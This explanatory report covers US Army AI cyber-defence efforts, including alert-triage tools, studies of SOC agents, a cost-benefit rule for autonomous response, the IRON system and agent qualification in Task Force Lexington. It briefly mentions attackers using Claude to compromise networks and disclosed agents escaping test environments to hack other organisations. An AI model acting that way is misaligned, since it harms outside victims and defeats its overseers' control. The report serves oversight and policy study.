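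Panoptic Junction is a separate tool for continuous monitoring. According to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*, it works in two stages. The first set of AI functions uses threat intelligence and the department's database of system authorisations to identify the most important risks to a particular part of the network. The second set searches the event logs for signs of those risks. If the depot's authorisation file recorded the old operating system on its scheduling server, Panoptic Junction could monitor the server for attacks on that operating system.

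This uses the paperwork that officials produce when they accept a risk, but it also makes detection depend on that paperwork being right. If the depot's staff had opened the server to outside connections without recording the change, the file would still list it as reachable only from internal computers, and the first stage might give it too low a priority.

The Army wants Panoptic Junction to catch intruders who *live off the land*, using legitimate programs already on a machine instead of bringing malicious ones. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group whose activity became public in May 2023, got into American critical infrastructure this way. Signatures work poorly against this approach because there may be no malicious program to recognise.

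### What does the 87% figure measure?

*Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), an Army article, reports that Panoptic Junction had an 87% success rate in detecting malicious activity in its prototype phase. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) repeated the figure a month later. Neither article defines "success rate". It most naturally means that the prototype detected 87 of every 100 malicious activities in the test, but it could also mean that 87% of the tool's verdicts were correct.

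Even on the natural reading, the 87% success rate does not account for false alarms. In the illustrative network, 100 of the 10 million daily events are hostile. A detector that catches 87 of them and wrongly flags 0.001% of the harmless events would raise about 100 false alerts a day, so nearly half its alerts would be real. A second detector that catches the same 87 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events would raise about 10,000 false alerts a day, and fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts would be real. Only the first would save analysts much work.

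The Army has not said how many attacks the test included, what kinds they were, or how existing tools would have done on the same data. An 87% detection rate would be unremarkable for noisy network scans but very good for intruders who avoid notice by using legitimate software already on the network.

Barrett told DefenseScoop in November 2024 that everything the prototype missed was either a failed attack or behaviour that could pass as benign. Either kind of miss could still matter. The department's rules require staff to report unsuccessful attempts too, and a failed attempt may warn of the next one. Intruders who use a system's own legitimate tools are trying to look benign. Without knowing how the assessors ruled out such intruders, an outsider cannot tell whether the prototype missed anything serious.

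Barrett also listed "false positive reduction" among the aims of the 12-month pilot planned next, so the prototype evidently raised too many false alarms. The Army does not appear to have published the pilot's results. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that in August 2026 Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said Panoptic Junction "does a really good job of identifying potential threats" and asked how to let it act on them. Its false-alarm rate will matter more if it does act, because false alarms would then interrupt working systems.

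### Results from outside the armed forces

Civilian studies give more detail, though none tests the Army's tools. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, who work for security companies, tested a system that learns from analysts' past decisions about alerts (*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, 2025). In a working operations centre, it reduced the alerts shown to analysts by 61% over six months, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. The reduction in the illustrative example was much larger, at 95%, for a similar rate of missed attacks. Because the system learns from analysts, it may also learn to close the real attacks that they habitually dismiss.

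Language-model agents have had more mixed results. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity through a working monitoring system. The agents received one alert at a time and could search the surrounding records before dismissing it or escalating it to a person. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack. The team compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

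Many of the misses came after searches that found nothing. One design, which chose each search based on the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, but only 30.3% when at least one returned something. An agent at the depot might likewise search for earlier activity from the strange address and close the case when it finds none, even though an intruder using a new address would have left none. Having agents review their own work made the results worse. In one such design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

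Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides between them or asks for more evidence. AIDA may dismiss an alert only if it has evidence that the activity is harmless or has investigated thoroughly enough to justify the dismissal. With the same GPT-4.1 model, it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It also did well with a much smaller open model, so much of the improvement seems to come from the rules for closing an alert. Buyers should therefore ask what a system must establish before it dismisses an alert, as well as which model it uses.

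GPT-4.1 is now well behind the best models, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what current agents would miss. AIDA's 3.1% also calls for caution, because two kinds of web-server scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in its test, and only two alerts involved an intruder gaining extra privileges on a machine. The test is therefore weak evidence of how AIDA would handle a patient intruder with a stolen password.

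Attacks were also far more common in the test than they usually are. The published rates imply that AIDA escalated about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or a little over 1%. If an operations centre had 100,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, AIDA would at the same rate send analysts more than 1,000 false alerts a day along with the real ones.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how analysts used an agent in a large university's operations centre. The agent could search records and draft a report but could not change anything on the network, and an analyst remained responsible for closing each case. Across 108 cases, six experienced analysts reused at least part of the agent's text in 91% but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The agent saved its most frequent users an estimated 30–50% of their time, although this figure relied on the analysts'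 own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

The study did not measure accuracy, because the analysts had seen the agent's reasoning before they decided, but their disagreements with the agent are still informative. The agent marked 40 cases as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of internet tunnel, which looked odd in each alert but was ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the agent could not have learned it with its tools. A military agent would similarly need somebody to explain that a certain unit always connects at strange hours during an exercise.

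At first the analysts were reluctant to use the agent, even when its text was correct. They became much more willing after the researchers added screenshots of the pages where it had found its evidence. With a screenshot, an analyst can confirm that a search result is genuine without repeating the search, but cannot tell whether the agent searched in the right place, which was the weakness Tsegai and colleagues found.

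In 26 cases the analysts deleted the agent's statements of uncertainty before filing the report. They may often have been right to, since they had information the agent lacked. But unless they recorded what resolved the uncertainty, anyone who later investigated a missed intrusion would find a confident report and no sign that the agent had flagged any uncertainty.

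## When may an AI system act on a network without asking first?

At the depot, the clerk denied making the strange login twenty minutes after it happened. An AI agent could have isolated the supply server within seconds. That would have stopped a real intruder early, but if the clerk had just been travelling, it would have halted deliveries unnecessarily. Unlike the agent in the university study, which could only draft reports, this one would have acted before an analyst checked its work, unless somebody had built in that check.

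### The case for speed

On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior executives from technology companies to the Pentagon for its AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, a half-day discussion of an imaginary crisis. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, the scenario is set in 2027, when a confrontation in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyber war against American military networks. The enemy uses AI to launch "salvo after salvo of attacks" that adapt to the Army's defences, arguably too fast for human defenders to keep up.

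Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, argued afterwards that AI tools can find and attack weaknesses faster than people can close them, so telling staff to "patch faster" is unrealistic. Some attacks will therefore get in. Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, said the Army already uses AI well to detect attacks and now needs agents that respond to them. If a system only warns someone, the damage may be done before that person reads the warning. Eubank said in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* that if AI only augments people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe".

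A real attack supports part of this argument. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected attackers using Claude. Claude ran open-source hacking tools with little human direction and compromised several networks at the same time, despite mistakes in its reasoning.

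The exercise is much weaker evidence. Its designers wrote the speed of the attacks into the scenario, and the participants discussed it as a seminar, without simulating the conflict move by move. The exercise did not test whether human defenders would have lost, or whether an autonomous defence would have done better. Many of the companies that took part, including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, also sell security software. But Eubank left with 19 points to work on, none of which was a product, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

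One of the biggest was what he called a "risk acceptance continuum", which would set out how much independence agents may have as circumstances change. Pugh suggested that under heavy attack in a conflict "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". The Army planned to test tools with two cyber defence units while Eubank's staff worked on the policy.

### Faster attacks on familiar weaknesses

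In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on cyber defence, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap AI models with *agentic offensive frameworks*, software that people originally wrote to test their own defences. These frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

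However, the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses exploited, and said the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

This weakens the case for autonomous response, because nobody has to respond overnight to an attack on a weakness that staff have already fixed. But a familiar attack that takes minutes instead of days leaves less time to ask permission. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an attacker can now find in minutes.

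The Pentagon would also find it hard to follow this advice quickly because of the three decades of postponed maintenance that Lieutenant General Stanton described. Until that work is done, attacks that good practice would have stopped will sometimes get through. The NCSC was also describing incidents reported by organisations in several sectors. A state preparing for war might save its best methods, so they may not appear in those reports.

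The NCSC updated its assessment on 1 December, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The test network had no deliberately planted flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to expose less of their networks to the internet and to install patches within hours. Although the November finding is good evidence of what attackers were doing that autumn, it is a poor guide to what they will be able to do next year.

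The NCSC also found that the autumn's attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. Letting an AI system act without asking first is easier to justify when it can identify an attack with near certainty.

### How sure is sure enough?

A simple rule shows how likely a real attack should be before a system acts without asking. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack. Let *L* be the harm the system avoids by acting on a real attack at once instead of waiting for a person. Let *C* be the harm it causes by taking the same action on a false alarm.

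If the system acts on many alerts like this one, it avoids on average *p* × *L* of harm per alert and causes (1 − *p*) × *C*. Acting is worthwhile when the first amount is larger than the second, which works out as:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Suppose 1 unit of harm is one person losing a morning's work. The figures below are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.

| Action | C | L | Act without asking if p is above |
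|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating an office laptop | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Isolating the supply server in peacetime | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Isolating the supply server in wartime | 50 | 200 | 20% |

The laptop's threshold is very low because a false alarm does little harm. If each alert had exactly a 5% chance of being correct, about 20 people with clean laptops would lose a morning for every infected laptop the system caught, and under the rule the benefit would still equal the harm. The system needs much stronger evidence to disconnect the supply server in peacetime because doing so stops deliveries. In wartime an intruder could do ten times as much damage before anyone responded, so the system should act even on an alert that is probably false.

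*L* also depends on how quickly a person can answer. If an analyst could always check the laptop within a minute or two, acting at once might avoid only 1 unit of harm, and the threshold would rise to 50%. If nobody is working the night shift, *L* grows every hour until morning. A staff shortage therefore lowers the threshold for autonomous action even if the software hasn't improved.

The system may also have a milder option. Suppose disabling the clerk's account would cause 2 units of harm on a false alarm and prevent 15 of the 20 units of harm on the server in peacetime. The threshold for disabling the account is then 12%. Once the account is disabled, isolating the server would prevent only the remaining 5 units, so the threshold for isolating it rises from 71% to 91%. If an alert has a 40% chance of being real, the system should disable the account by itself and ask the duty officer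 before isolating the server.

The rule works only if *p* is a real probability. A classifier's score of 0.87 does not mean an 87% chance of an attack, so staff have to check what share of past alerts with that score were real. In the earlier example, only 1% of the unfiltered alerts were real, too few to justify isolating even a laptop. After the AI filter, 16% were real, so an average filtered alert would justify isolating the laptop but not the server, even in wartime.

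War would change that share too. If hostile events became ten times as common and the software performed as before, analysts would receive about 970 true alerts a day and 500 false ones, so 66% would be real. The probabilities that staff had assigned to the software's scores in peacetime would then be too low. Staff would need to recalculate them, but would have little data to do so on the first night.

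The rule is also applied to each alert separately, which can be dangerous when many alerts share a cause. If a routine software update makes every laptop at the depot look infected, the system may isolate all of them, and the harm is far more than 1 unit each because nobody has a working computer to fix the problem with. An enemy who learned the thresholds could also cause false alarms on purpose. A sensible precaution is to cap the number of machines the system may isolate in an hour before it has to ask.

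### Who sets C and L?

Suppose the alert with a 40% chance of being real comes in, and isolating the server is the only action available. In peacetime the system waits for the duty officer, because 40% is below the 71% threshold. In wartime it isolates the server at once, because 40% is above the 20% threshold. The login, the evidence and the software are the same in both cases. The person who changed *L* from 20 to 200, perhaps weeks before the alert, made the decision to take the server offline, and the software only calculated when that decision applied.

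*C* should probably rise under a wartime setting too, because a division about to fight needs its spare parts more than one in barracks. If *C* rises tenfold to 500, the threshold goes back to 71%. Any "risk acceptance continuum" should therefore include estimates of how much worse a wrongful disconnection, as well as an intrusion, would be in war.

People in different posts will be tempted to set these numbers differently. The depot's commander feels the full effect of a halted delivery, but much of the harm from an intruder who moves on falls on other people's networks, so a commander deciding alone may set the threshold too high. The Army's service provider may set it too low, because it has to deal with the intrusion but doesn't have to explain the missing parts to a division. The supply officer is the best source for *C* and the security staff for *L*, but somebody with authority over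 both the deliveries and the network has to approve the result. The record should show who approved it and when it expires.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is more cautious about autonomous defence. He opens *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political. An attacker's program can check whether it has succeeded, because the break-in either works or fails. A defender often has no such signal, and acts on systems that people are using. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's examples of defensive changes that cause disruption: a patch that takes down the connection remote staff use, and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working. Chismon concludes that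 a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

For the office laptop, this seems too strict. A commander who has approved a 5% threshold has already weighed that kind of action, and asking again each time would give the intruder longer without telling the commander much. Chismon's own agency also offers a framework that sorts automated actions by risk, using five tests:

- **Reach:** how much of the network the action affects.
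- **Impact:** how much harm it could do.
- **Criticality:** how important the affected systems are.
- **Predictability:** how well people can foresee what will happen.
- **Reversibility:** whether they can put things back.

All five are mainly about *C*. The Army's exercise was mostly about *L*, because its scenario focused on what happens when defenders are too slow. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement between the five and the exercise, and a commander needs both numbers.

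The British government is developing Cyber Shield, a national defence capability whose agents would find weaknesses and defend against attacks "without necessarily needing human intervention", according to Computer Weekly. Chismon says making such actions safe enough is an unsolved research problem, and organisations should begin with low-risk uses such as summarising threat reports for analysts.

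### Project Griffin

The Army's main attempt to let AI respond to attacks is Project Griffin, one of three projects that followed the tabletop exercise. In another, the Army will try to let Panoptic Junction act on the threats it finds, and the third uses agents to assess the security of the Army's network and suppliers. In August 2026 the Army asked companies for a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces part of the request, which covers the Army's share of the department's network.

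IRON would receive alerts from the Army's many sensors in nearly real time and separate real threats from false alarms. When activity meets a set threshold, IRON would examine the context, apply the Army's policies and choose a response. It would carry out the response through *policy enforcement points*, the tools that put security decisions into effect. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* names two of these tools, the endpoint manager Tychon and Microsoft's Defender antivirus program. IRON therefore wouldn't need its own program on every laptop, but it could do anything those tools can do, as long as the Army allows it.

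The AI system's commands so far fall into seven groups, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. The request also mentions isolating computers. These actions need very different thresholds for proceeding without approval, since blocking one foreign address may affect nobody, while a patch can change how a server works for everyone who uses it.

The Army wants both its own and the Pentagon's administrators to be able to set, adjust and audit IRON's confidence thresholds. At the depot, IRON might disable the clerk's account at 12% confidence but isolate the server only at 91%. As with the alert filter, administrators should enter only thresholds approved by someone with the authority to accept the risk.

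The 2012 manual normally requires approval for a disconnection. For IRON, that approval would have to be given before the alert, as a standing order for a particular kind of server and level of evidence. Otherwise the software would act before anyone had authorized it.

IRON must also create or update a service ticket for every action, which gives the Army an automatic audit trail. A ticket listing only the action and time, such as "server isolated at 02:11", would be of little help to investigators. They would also need the evidence IRON used, the probability it calculated, the threshold in force at the time and the name of whoever approved that threshold.

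The Army also asked for a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at the higher tiers within seconds. If IRON isolates the server half a second after deciding to, the duty officer has no time to stop it. The switch is useful only if serious actions wait in a queue long enough for somebody to notice them, and that delay gives up some of the speed that justified using IRON.

It is unclear how independently IRON will act at first. The request describes software that acts automatically, but AFCEA reported that Pugh told the August conference it would respond together with a human operator, or "perhaps in the future even autonomously". He acknowledged that legal and policy questions remain open. The project covers defence inside the Army's own network, and defensive action outside that network would raise harder questions.

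Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, worried that attackers might take over the agents and that a cheap pilot might lead to very large bills. AI companies usually charge by the *token*, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so a system that investigates every alert thoroughly costs more than one that decides after a brief look. If the Army were trying to save money, it would have a reason to act on alerts or dismiss them based on weaker evidence.

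More than 100 companies submitted proposals, and in October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology services company. The two awards total $2.6 million, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026). World Wide Technology is working with the company Crogl to connect AI agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use, and one of its vice presidents described the work as a prototype. The awards are small for a network the size of the Army's, so they show that the Army is testing autonomous response, not that it has decided to rely on it.

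### Which actions can people undo?

IRON must have an "undo" function that reverses the commands it has sent to other tools. This lowers *C*, because a false alarm does less damage if somebody can correct it quickly. But some effects of a command can remain after IRON reverses it.

| Action | How staff reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary firewall block | Lift it, or let it expire | Orders that arrived late or never arrived |
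| Disabling an account | Enable it again | Work its owner could not do at a critical time |
| Isolating a server | Reconnect it | Missed deliveries, and an intruder who knows that somebody noticed |
| Switching off a server | Start it again | The loss of everything in its memory, including evidence |
| Installing a patch | Remove it or restore an earlier copy | Lost or damaged data, and other programs that have stopped working |
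| Deleting a file | Restore a backup, if there is one | The loss of anything newer than the backup |

A temporary firewall block is the best candidate for automatic use because it ends even if everyone forgets about it. Designers could make other actions expire too. For example, IRON could isolate the supply server for 15 minutes and call the duty officer, who would extend the isolation or let it lapse. If the officer doesn't answer, deliveries resume but the attack might too, so the commander also has to decide in advance what happens when nobody responds.

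Undoing an action also requires being able to reach the affected machine. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many of them could not receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. An AI agent with permission to patch thousands of machines could cause the same problem, although the CrowdStrike failure was an ordinary software error. Testing a patch on a few machines first would limit the damage but leave the others exposed for longer.

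Disconnecting the supply server may have consequences that can't be undone within minutes. Reconnecting it restores the schedule, but doesn't put a missing part on a truck that has already left. The people judging whether an action is reversible therefore need to ask how soon it would harm the mission, as well as whether the tool can undo it.

### The side effects of automated changes

Stanton had already said he would refuse an agent's configuration change if he did not understand it. In November 2026, he asked an audience to imagine automating a configuration change on the networks they were responsible for, according to *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026). He warned them about the change's second- and third-order effects and said that in warfighting "the consequences are non-trivial".

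Suppose an agent finds a flaw in the depot's scheduling software and installs the correct patch. The patch closes the flaw but also switches off an old encryption method that the warehouse's handheld scanners still need, so the scanners stop reporting which parts have left the building. By the next day the server's stock records are wrong, and the server orders parts the depot already has but not the ones that have run out. The agent did what its makers intended, and a security dashboard would show an improvement.

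These side effects make *C* hard to estimate. The commander may have based the value of 50 on a halted delivery schedule, without knowing about the scanners. The department's networks include so many old and unusual systems that probably nobody has a complete list of such connections.

Stanton said the department must automate its configuration changes and use agents in its defence, or it will fall behind enemies who use AI. But it first has to simplify and standardise its networks and give defenders a clear view of them. If a thousand servers are standard, staff can test a change on one and it will probably work on the rest, but if people have set them up differently, staff have to test it on each one.

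He also wants to limit how far a risk that one commander accepts can spread. Under *zero trust*, an approach that assumes intruders may already be inside the network, staff divide it into small segments and check what crosses between them. A corps commander could then accept a risk within the corps, while security controls stop it from reaching the wider classified network. The same boundaries could contain an agent's mistake, as long as the agent doesn't have permission to change them.

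The department aims to reach its target level of zero trust by the end of the 2027 financial year, but Stanton warned that these systems are complex and people need training to run them. If the department deploys autonomous agents before it segments its networks, the agents' mistakes will be able to spread further.

### Defenders that learn in simulators

An agent might learn the side effects of its actions by trial and error. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, gains or loses points depending on the results, and gradually favours the actions that score well. Dotterrer and colleagues report that most current research on autonomous cyber defence uses this method. Training takes a very large number of attempts, and commanders would not let an untrained agent disconnect real servers thousands of times, so researchers train these agents in simulated networks.

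Australian defence researchers developed CybORG, one of the best-known simulators. In a public contest that used it, a defender and a simulated attacker took turns acting on a network of 13 computers. The defender could examine a machine, remove a malicious program, set up a decoy or restore a machine from a clean copy. It lost 1 point for each restoration, because restoring a machine interrupted work, and 10 points for each turn in which the attacker disrupted the main operational server.

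These penalties serve the same purpose as *C* and *L*. A defender trained with them will restore machines readily because the designers set a low penalty for restoration. If restoring the depot's server does far more harm than that penalty reflects, the program will restore it too readily, and the designers will have to work out the right penalty before retraining it.

Dotterrer and colleagues say that such agents are good at fast tactical choices, such as adjusting firewall rules under time pressure, but struggle with unfamiliar networks and with tasks that depend on context. There are several reasons for this:

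- **The network changes.** A defender that learned to choose among actions on 13 particular machines may have no way to act on a fourteenth, while a real base adds and removes machines every week.
- **The attackers are limited.** The defender learns to beat the opponents its designers programmed, and a human or AI attacker may do something else.
- **The information is too tidy.** A simulator knows the true state of every machine and decides what to reveal. Real sensors fail, send duplicate records and sometimes cover only part of the network.
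- **The consequences are missing.** A simulated server has no warehouse scanners depending on it unless somebody adds them.

Training on many different simulated networks helps, but only with differences the designers thought to include. Language-model agents have an advantage because they have learned about many kinds of software and can read a network's documentation. They could probably work out what an unfamiliar server does, but they couldn't know that a division is waiting for its parts unless somebody told them or wrote it down where they could find it.

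### Two contests in automatic patching

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has twice run large public contests in automatic defence. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas in 2016, seven computer systems competed without human help to find flaws in software, repair their own copies and attack their opponents' copies. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

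Under the contest's rules, a program went out of service for a round when a system replaced it with a patched version, so patching everything at once could lose points. The competitors had to weigh the harm from a possible attack against the certain loss of service from patching, much as the depot's commander does. But the organisers had fixed the rules and scoring in advance, and the contest used a limited set of program formats and types of flaw. Dotterrer and colleagues say the systems' methods were too closely tied to these conditions to work on varied software and networks.

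DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested systems that combined such methods with language models on widely used open-source software. Together, the finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, a group of university and industry researchers, won the $4 million first prize. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are now a low estimate of what AI can do.

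The 2025 systems worked on copies of source code, where a failed patch harmed nobody and tests could show whether the program still ran. For that work *C* is close to zero, so an agent can write and test a hundred patches overnight without asking anyone. Installing one on the supply server could still halt deliveries, and tests on a copy won't show whether the patch disrupts the warehouse scanners unless the copy includes them.

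## How do AI agents and people share a cyber team?

In April 2026, U.S. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a small unit that builds AI agents to do the same jobs as people on its cyber teams. By October, some of these agents were working on the Army's live network while people checked their work. Almost everything public about the project comes from Lieutenant General Eubank, who leads the command and has described the project at two conferences.

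### Task Force Lexington

The task force has eight to ten civilian and military members, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). Eubank's staff had travelled to the West Coast to ask experts how to bring AI into the command, and came back convinced that a few people should work on it full time. Anyone in the command can now ask the task force for help, such as with writing situation reports or building agents that attack the Army's own systems to test them.

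Every agent gets a work role. The first roles included developer, data engineer, host analyst (who examines individual computers for signs of an intruder) and exploitation analyst (who looks for ways into target networks). In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), Eubank describes the next steps. The agent has a *job qualification record*, the list of tasks a soldier must demonstrate to qualify for a role. The task force trains the agent and sends it on a mission "with a human watching". When the agent makes a mistake, staff teach it the right way and return it to training.

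Eubank said the agents are trained to the same standard as people, and that the task force took about 45 days to create and train agents that mimic human workflows. A person has up to twelve months to qualify.

By August the command had agents on its red team, which plays the attacker in tests, and 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the DODIN every day. A mission element is a small group drawn from a larger team. DefenseScoop's wording leaves unclear whether the 17 include elements of cyber protection teams, while AFCEA lists those separately. Neither reports how many agents an element contains or what the elements have found.

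*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that two months later the task force had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made up of agents, including network analysts and analytic support. It had built agents for these roles and was running them in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. After people have watched and retrained the agents there, the command lets them into the Army's part of the DODIN "over time". "Mapped out" probably means that each role now has an agent, since Eubank did not say that a complete team of agents had carried out a mission on the live network.

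He said that none of the agents had "strayed", a natural concern because AI companies had recently disclosed that their own agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. But an agent that stays within bounds can still dismiss a real intruder, and the Army has published no figures on such mistakes.

### How an agent gains more freedom

The command starts each agent under tight limits and loosens them as the agent improves. Eubank said his staff based these limits on what people had learned over the years about running, defending and attacking networks, and that they planned to "incrementally reduce" them. People check an agent's work on the network and retrain the agent before moving on with it to the next task.

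A governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may do a particular task unsupervised, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. Approving one task at a time makes sense, because a single agent may be reliable at one part of a job and poor at another. For example, a host-analyst agent at the supply depot might progress like this:

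1. In the sandbox, it examines copies of old login records, and staff compare its answers with what really happened.
2. On the live network, it reads the depot's logs and recommends what to do about each alert, but an analyst makes every decision.
3. It closes one kind of harmless alert by itself, such as logins from a known supplier, and an analyst reviews a sample.
4. It disables accounts by itself when the evidence meets a threshold that the commander has approved.

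The Army has not published its own steps, what an agent must achieve to move up, or who sits on the board. The third and fourth steps both involve accepting a risk on somebody's network, so the board needs either a member with the authority to do that or approval from someone who has it.

Eubank also hasn't described how the command would tighten the guardrails again. Old approvals could accumulate, as exclusions from detection rules do, so the board could give each approval an expiry date.

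The Army did not expect to reach this point so soon. Roman reported in July 2025 that Army Cyber Command had a roadmap for pairing people with AI, starting with assisted operations and reaching "semi-autonomous digital agents by 2033". The roadmap grew out of an order Lieutenant General Barrett gave in spring 2023. The command had an AI Governance Board in 2025, but its first job was overseeing QUESCRIBE, a program that reviews documents. If the same board now decides which agents may work unsupervised, its decisions have become much more serious in about a year.

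Eubank told DefenseScoop that the task force was "way ahead" of where he had expected. The published roadmap does not define "semi-autonomous", so it is hard to judge how far ahead. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, told the August conference that Army policies "don't make sense for a lot of what we are trying to do" with agents, according to AFCEA.

### Do Eubank's two accounts agree?

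Eubank spoke in August and again in October about who carries the risk and how closely people supervise the agents.

| Subject | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries the risk | "Humans are all responsible for risk" | Press reports give no new statement |
| Who is in the loop | People are "in and on the loop" | All work is "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" |
| What may change | Staff discuss daily which risks an agent could answer for | The board may let agents do some tasks unsupervised |

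Nothing he said about risk in October contradicts his August statement that the command had not let any agent "assume risk on their own behalf". His wording suggests that the command might allow this one day, although Army doctrine would not permit it. If the board lets an agent close alerts unsupervised, the people who approved that have therefore accepted the risk of a missed intruder.

His statements about human oversight conflict if taken literally. In August he said people were on the loop for some work, but in October he said they were in the loop for all of it, with a person approving each action. That would mean supervision had become closer while he was describing looser guardrails.

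The practice he described changed much less than the labels. Ceder reports that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*, which draws on a Breaking Defense article, adds that people review the agents' output before giving them more work. An agent that examines a hundred computers between reviews does so without approval for each one. People are in the loop for each assignment, but at best on the loop for many of its steps. In October, Eubank probably used "in the loop" to mean any arrangement in which a person checks the work before it goes further.

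If that reading is right, his accounts are consistent, and as of mid-October the board had not yet released any agent to work unsupervised. The Army could settle the question by listing what an agent may do between two check-ins.

### Is an agent like a recruit?

"We're treating each one of these agents just like a human operator," Eubank said in October, "so they are basic." *Basic* is also the lowest of the three proficiency levels in the department's qualification scheme, though he did not say whether he meant that level.

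The comparison gives the command a sensible starting point because the command already has lists of what a host analyst must be able to do, experienced people who can judge the work, and a habit of giving newcomers little authority until they have earned more. A work role also makes clear what an agent is for, so anyone can see that the depot's host-analyst agent is doing someone else's job if it starts rewriting firewall rules.

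But the qualification scheme makes assumptions about people that may not be true of an agent. According to the Department of War's *An Introduction to DoW Cyber Workforce Management* (2025), the first stage of qualification shows that a person has at least 70% of the knowledge a role requires. Eight items are compulsory in every role, including networking, risk management, the relevant law and ethics, and the effects of a cybersecurity failure on operations. This is a reasonable test for people, because someone who has learned 70% of a subject can usually reason through much of the rest or knows when to ask. A language model has read a great deal about all eight subjects and would probably pass easily, but it might still close an alert because one search came back empty, as the agents in Tsegai and colleagues' study did.

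The second stage, on the job, is a better test of an agent, but it still leaves much untested. An examiner who watches a recruit handle ten cases well also assumes that the recruit will notice if the building is on fire, will remember tomorrow what the supply officer said today, and knows that a careless mistake could end a career. An agent may have none of this unless its designers supply it. It needs a record of what the supply officer said, and nobody can discipline it for a careless mistake.

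Agents and people also learn from mistakes differently. When a sergeant corrects a recruit, the recruit normally keeps every other skill. Eubank said that an agent "retrains itself" after a correction, but did not explain what changes. If staff add a written instruction, such as "ask the depot before treating a weekend login as hostile", anyone can read it and remove it later. Adjusting the model itself may improve how it handles weekend logins but make it worse at something staff did not think to check.

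### What does an agent's qualification prove?

The Army already accepts completion of a course as good enough evidence of soldiers' skills to replace some individual testing. According to U.S. Army Cyber Command's *Agreements streamline work role qualifications for Army cyber warriors* (2025), the Army and Cyber Command agreed in February 2025 that warrant officers who had completed a particular basic course since January 2023 needed no further training to be certified as host analysts.

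This reasoning is stronger for agents in one respect. If the task force tests one agent thoroughly and makes 16 exact copies, it has in effect tested all 17, whereas 17 people who pass the same course still differ. But the copies are identical only if they have the same model, instructions, tools and permissions. Giving one copy access to a new database may change what it does.

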